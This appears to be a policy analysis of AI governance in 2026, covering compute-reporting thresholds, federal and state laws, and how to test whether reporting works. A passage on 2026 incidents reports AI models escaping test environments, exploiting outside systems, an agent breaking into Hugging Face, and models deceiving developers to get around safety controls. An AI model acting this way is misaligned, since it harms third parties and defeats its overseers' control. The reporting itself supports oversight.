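The US government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to an advanced AI model. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A developer that declined to join the voluntary process would have to consider that the government might stop its model anyway.

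An official confirmed that agencies had finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026), and had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview given to companies, and groups on the left and right wanted the White House to publish the document (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't tell which models qualify or whether a review has ever changed a release.

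On 29 September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of checks:

- controls within each company that track how models behave during training and use
- an internal team that verifies those controls
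- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and has problems fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Whether they meet those deadlines will be an early sign of whether they keep their promises.

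Observers disagree about how voluntary the system is. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". But Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The June episode supports their view, although one case can't show how often officials would use such pressure. Unlike with greenhouse gas reporting, the government has at times been stricter in practice than its legal text.

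### Compute thresholds in state and European law

Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer applies in federal policy, but two states have since written it into law. The European Union uses a lower one.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state | January 2026 |
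| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

Under California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, developers must count the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. The federal proposal left the counting method unclear. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer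 to California's law.

Both state laws cover developers based on compute and require them to disclose safety plans and incidents. Neither reproduces the federal duty to report a planned training run or the location of a computing cluster.

The EU's law is closer to Biden's compute-reporting rule. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have been below Biden's threshold but is well above the EU's. American companies that offer their models in Europe have to comply, so a European regulator may now receive notice of training runs that developers no longer have to report to the US government.

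None of these laws has yet been through a change to a rival government, but the state laws do face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress considered overriding state laws earlier in the year. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

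None of the three main proposals on advanced AI had become law by 4 December. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. Obernolte helped to lead the original version but has not signed on to this one.
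- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations for testing.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into developing them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

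The SAFE AI Act's limits on resources could bring training compute back into federal law, but the draft leaves that choice to the centre. Limits on compute would be stronger than Biden's order, which only called for companies to report it.

Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for agreement between the parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as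 uncertain.

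## What the survival of compute reporting would and would not show

The United States no longer requires companies to tell the federal government about large training runs, but the European Union has a similar rule and a future president could restore the American one. If a new government keeps such a rule, how much that shows about whether the rule works depends on what the rule is meant to achieve and why the government kept it.

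### The chain from a report to lower risk

The purpose of compute reporting is to make serious harm from AI less likely. It can do so only if five things happen in turn:

1. Companies report their large training runs.
2. The reports are accurate.
3. Officials read them.
4. Officials make different decisions because of what they read.
5. Those decisions reduce the risk.

Suppose each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). Learning for certain that companies file reports would raise this only to 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

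A rule's survival is mainly evidence about whether companies report, since a repealed rule produces no reports. Even if the rule survives, companies may not report, because a government can keep the duty in law but postpone the deadlines, as with greenhouse gas reporting. Survival could also suggest that officials used the reports, but only if the new government kept the rule for that reason. Survival doesn't show whether the reports were accurate or whether the risk fell.

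Little is publicly known about any of these links for the federal duty of 2023 to 2025. The Commerce Department chose which companies to survey in January 2024, and outsiders can't check whether it missed any or whether every company answered.

Accuracy is uncertain partly because companies can count compute in different ways. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that there was no standard method. A developer who starts from the hardware has to estimate utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training uses. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, puts the training compute of its large model at about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. That figure is based on utilisation measured while training a smaller model, and is about 2.2 times what a standard assumption of 30 per cent would have given. The difference had no legal effect,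 because both figures are far below any threshold. But a company that assumed 30 per cent and calculated 6 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 1.3 × 10²⁶, which was above the federal threshold.

There is no public account of who read the survey answers or what they did with them. But the Commerce Department used the same threshold in a January 2025 export rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department's reason was that training compute is a reasonable proxy for performance, and it could have concluded this without the survey.

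### The dispute over compute thresholds

Accurate reports are useful only if the threshold picks out the models that matter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and companies can estimate the compute in advance. Heim and Koessler add that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure, and that using less compute to avoid the threshold generally makes the model weaker. They also note that the duty falls mostly on rich companies, because very large training runs are expensive.

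Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. Officials would look more closely at any model above the threshold, and tests of what it can do would help decide which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk that should not decide whether a company may go ahead with something dangerous.

Critics object that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a model with a dangerous capability takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years at the slowest rate and about 2.8 × 10²² at the fastest. In either case, a company could then train the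 model without having to report it. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model, rules based on compute would probably stop being feasible.

Another problem is that neither Biden's order nor the EU's threshold counted the compute used for inference, which is when a trained model answers questions. Developers can get better answers by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it uses more compute for inference. The paper also reviews work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a model that someone has already trained.

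*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, although developers were quickly raising that limit. One option is to keep the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and add a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose further training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Another is to count all the compute used to develop and run a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that this would be more intrusive, because the government would have to learn what companies were using their chips for.

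A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a run that is exceptional now will soon be ordinary. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10²⁵. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 2023 threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. In October the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft American bill with a threshold of 10²⁵, arguing that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The same threshold can therefore miss an efficient,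 dangerous model while covering large, harmless ones. Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to how regulators use thresholds, which is mainly to decide which models to examine. Ansari also considers training compute a useful first screen, but not enough on its own. Much therefore depends on whether officials update the threshold and follow up the reports.

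Legislators can avoid some of these problems by basing duties on what a model can do, as Trump's 2026 order does for hacking. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would take a similar approach. But officials can't test a model until someone has built it, so they would lose the early warning that compute reports give.

### Five cases compared

The table compares five ways a reporting rule could last or come back. Each case starts from a 50 per cent probability that the rule works, meaning that its reports lead officials to better decisions. The probabilities are invented, but they show roughly how the cases differ.

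| What happens | Chance of this if the rule works | Chance of this if it doesn't | Probability that the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new government leaves a reporting statute alone | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| A hostile government reads the reports, reviews the rule and keeps it | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| The rule stays in force while its threshold becomes obsolete | 60% | 85% | 41% |
| Large developers that already comply defend the rule | 80% | 70% | 53% |
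| One government repeals the rule and a later one restores it | 30% | 20% | 60% |

When a new government leaves a statute alone, that is very weak evidence that the statute works, because the government may never have considered repealing it. For example, SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, will probably stay in force after Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027. But his successor, Xavier Becerra, is also a Democrat, so the law would not have survived a rival government.

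A hostile review would be much better evidence. Suppose a new administration had campaigned against compute reporting, but kept it after reading two years of reports and questioning the officials who used them. It could have seen whether the reports were accurate and had changed any decisions, though not whether they had prevented a catastrophe. Outsiders could not read the confidential reports, so they would need a published account of the review that included the reasons for keeping the rule. A government might keep it to help enforce export controls, for example, even if the rule did nothing for safety.

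If the threshold becomes obsolete and nobody changes it, the rule's survival may count against it, because officials who read the reports would probably notice that they were full of ordinary models or that important ones were missing. Companies also have little reason to oppose a rule that no longer covers any important model, so it may last for that reason. However, a government might keep an old threshold because companies value predictable law.

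Support from large developers is ambiguous evidence that a rule works. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for disclosure and outside audits among both large AI developers and safety advocates. Developers might support a rule because it reduces risk, or because they already comply and their smaller rivals would have to start. Opposition is ambiguous too, because companies would also object to a rule that was expensive and useless. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, nonetheless took companies' objections as a sign that the law was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If support and opposition both count in a rule's favour, neither is evidence that it works. Support would be more informative if developers defended a requirement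 that cost them a lot and gave them no advantage over rivals.

Inertia cannot explain why a government restores a repealed rule, but an alarming new model could prompt the decision whether or not the earlier reports had been useful. The decision would be better evidence that the reports were useful if officials explained what they had learned from them. For the federal reporting duty, the official record contains only one survey they could cite.

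### Years without a catastrophe

When the yearly risk is low, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a rule works, though its defenders might also cite them. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent without the rule and 0.5 per cent with it. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is then about 96.1 per cent without the rule (0.99⁴) and 98.0 per cent with it (0.995⁴). The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that the rule halves the risk should think it about 50.5 per cent likely after four such years.

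At that rate, it would take about 138 quiet years to double the odds. The federal duty lasted less than 15 months, which gives a ratio of about 1.006. A smaller effect would be even harder to detect. If the rule cut the yearly risk only from 1 to 0.9 per cent, the ratio for four quiet years would be 1.004.

Less serious incidents happen more often, so counting them can give more evidence of whether the rule works. Suppose they occur at random, averaging six a year if the rule has no effect and three if it works. A year with exactly three incidents would then be about 2.5 times as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't, which would raise the probability that it works from 50 to 72 per cent.

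Enough incidents occurred in 2026 to make such a count possible. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The agent used two models, one of them an internal prototype. Officials might have learned from a compute report that the prototype existed, but not that OpenAI would test it with safeguards switched off.

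California's incident reports may miss many such cases. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also covers some other events, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor asked for ways to include more loss-of-control incidents.

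Incident counts are hard to interpret because a good reporting rule can make more incidents visible. Researchers would need at least one count that the rule doesn't affect, which could come from victims' own announcements. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible.

### The revocation and the return of early access

Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 is very weak evidence that compute reporting had failed, because his party had promised it before the election. If there was a 97 per cent chance that he would revoke a useful reporting duty and a 99 per cent chance that he would revoke a useless one, the revocation would lower the probability that the duty was useful from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

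The return of early access in June 2026 also doesn't show that compute reporting had worked. Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, doesn't mention training compute. It suggests that the administration had come to want information about advanced models before release, as Biden's had. But officials could want that information whether or not the 2024 survey had been valuable.

Government testing has at least affected a release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked for a staged release of GPT-5.6 so that it could assess the model's capabilities first. The public release followed on 9 July. This is evidence that government access to a model can change a release decision, but it doesn't show that compute reports can do the same or that the delay made anyone safer.

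The newer system is also hard to judge from outside. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, but that number measures only activity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework for early access was still unpublished in mid-October.

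### Evidence that would test compute reporting

An audit could show whether companies report their training runs accurately. The auditor would take a random sample of reports and calculate each run's compute twice, once from the size of the model and its training data, and once from the number of chips and how long they ran. Cloud providers' records could reveal unreported runs.

The auditor would have to be independent of the companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Auditors must register, may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years,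 according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But the laws don't require AI companies to have an audit. In November the state published recommendations to make independent checks compulsory and suggested that officials might assign the auditors.

Officials could also keep a log of what they did because of each report. Suppose 15 companies report every quarter, and six of the year's 60 reports prompt security inspections, two of which find serious weaknesses. That would be good evidence that reports change decisions, and fairly good evidence that they reduce the risk of theft. Officials might exaggerate their usefulness, so before reading each report they should record what they already plan to do, and an auditor should check the entries. The government could publish the totals without revealing any company's secrets.

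Comparing states with and without a rule is hard because the same few companies sell the same models in all of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, but a company that improves its security for California has probably improved it for Texas as well. Researchers could instead compare models just above a reporting threshold with models just below it, as others did with power plants. If companies subject to the rule protect their models better than similar companies that are exempt, the rule may be the reason. If many training runs stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold, companies are probably avoiding it. Few models have been close enough to the threshold for this comparison so far, but the forecast growth would provide more. Researchers could also compare what European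 and American officials knew about the same model before its release, since only the Europeans receive compulsory notices based on training compute.

All this evidence would be more convincing if the government set its criteria for success before the first reports arrived. For example, it could commit itself to the following:

- The reports cover at least 95 per cent of the large training runs that auditors can find.
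- In nine reports out of ten, the audited total is within 50 per cent of the company's figure.
- Officials review every report of a planned run before training starts.
- The log shows at least one important decision a year that officials would otherwise have made differently.
- Officials review the threshold every year and publish their reasons for keeping or changing it.

Setting the numbers early matters more than their exact values, because otherwise defenders and critics can choose whichever measure suits them after seeing the results. The government should also set a date for judging the policy. When SB 53 had been in force for about a month, Wiener reasonably thought it was too soon to assess. Without a date, its supporters could keep saying that for years.

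### The value of keeping a reporting system

Defenders can reply that a reporting system is worth keeping before anyone has shown that it works, because it must exist before anyone can improve it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a similar argument about SB 53. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A law requiring companies to disclose evidence can help governments write better laws later. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and expects California to strengthen it.

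Less than 11 months after California's law took effect, the state's November recommendations proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would be a new form of compute reporting. Legislators can add these duties to a law that already defines which companies it covers and which office receives their reports.

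Federal policy gives some support to the same argument. The testing institute's survival probably made it easier to arrange early access when officials began to worry about hacking. Compute reporting had ended, so those officials had no regular reports showing how training runs had grown or which companies planned larger ones.

This argument for keeping a system depends on somebody improving it. Besides creating paperwork for companies, a reporting duty gives officials reports to process and may lead legislators to assume that the problem has been dealt with. The argument is therefore strongest in a rule's first few years, and much weaker after ten years in which nobody has audited the reports or reconsidered the threshold.
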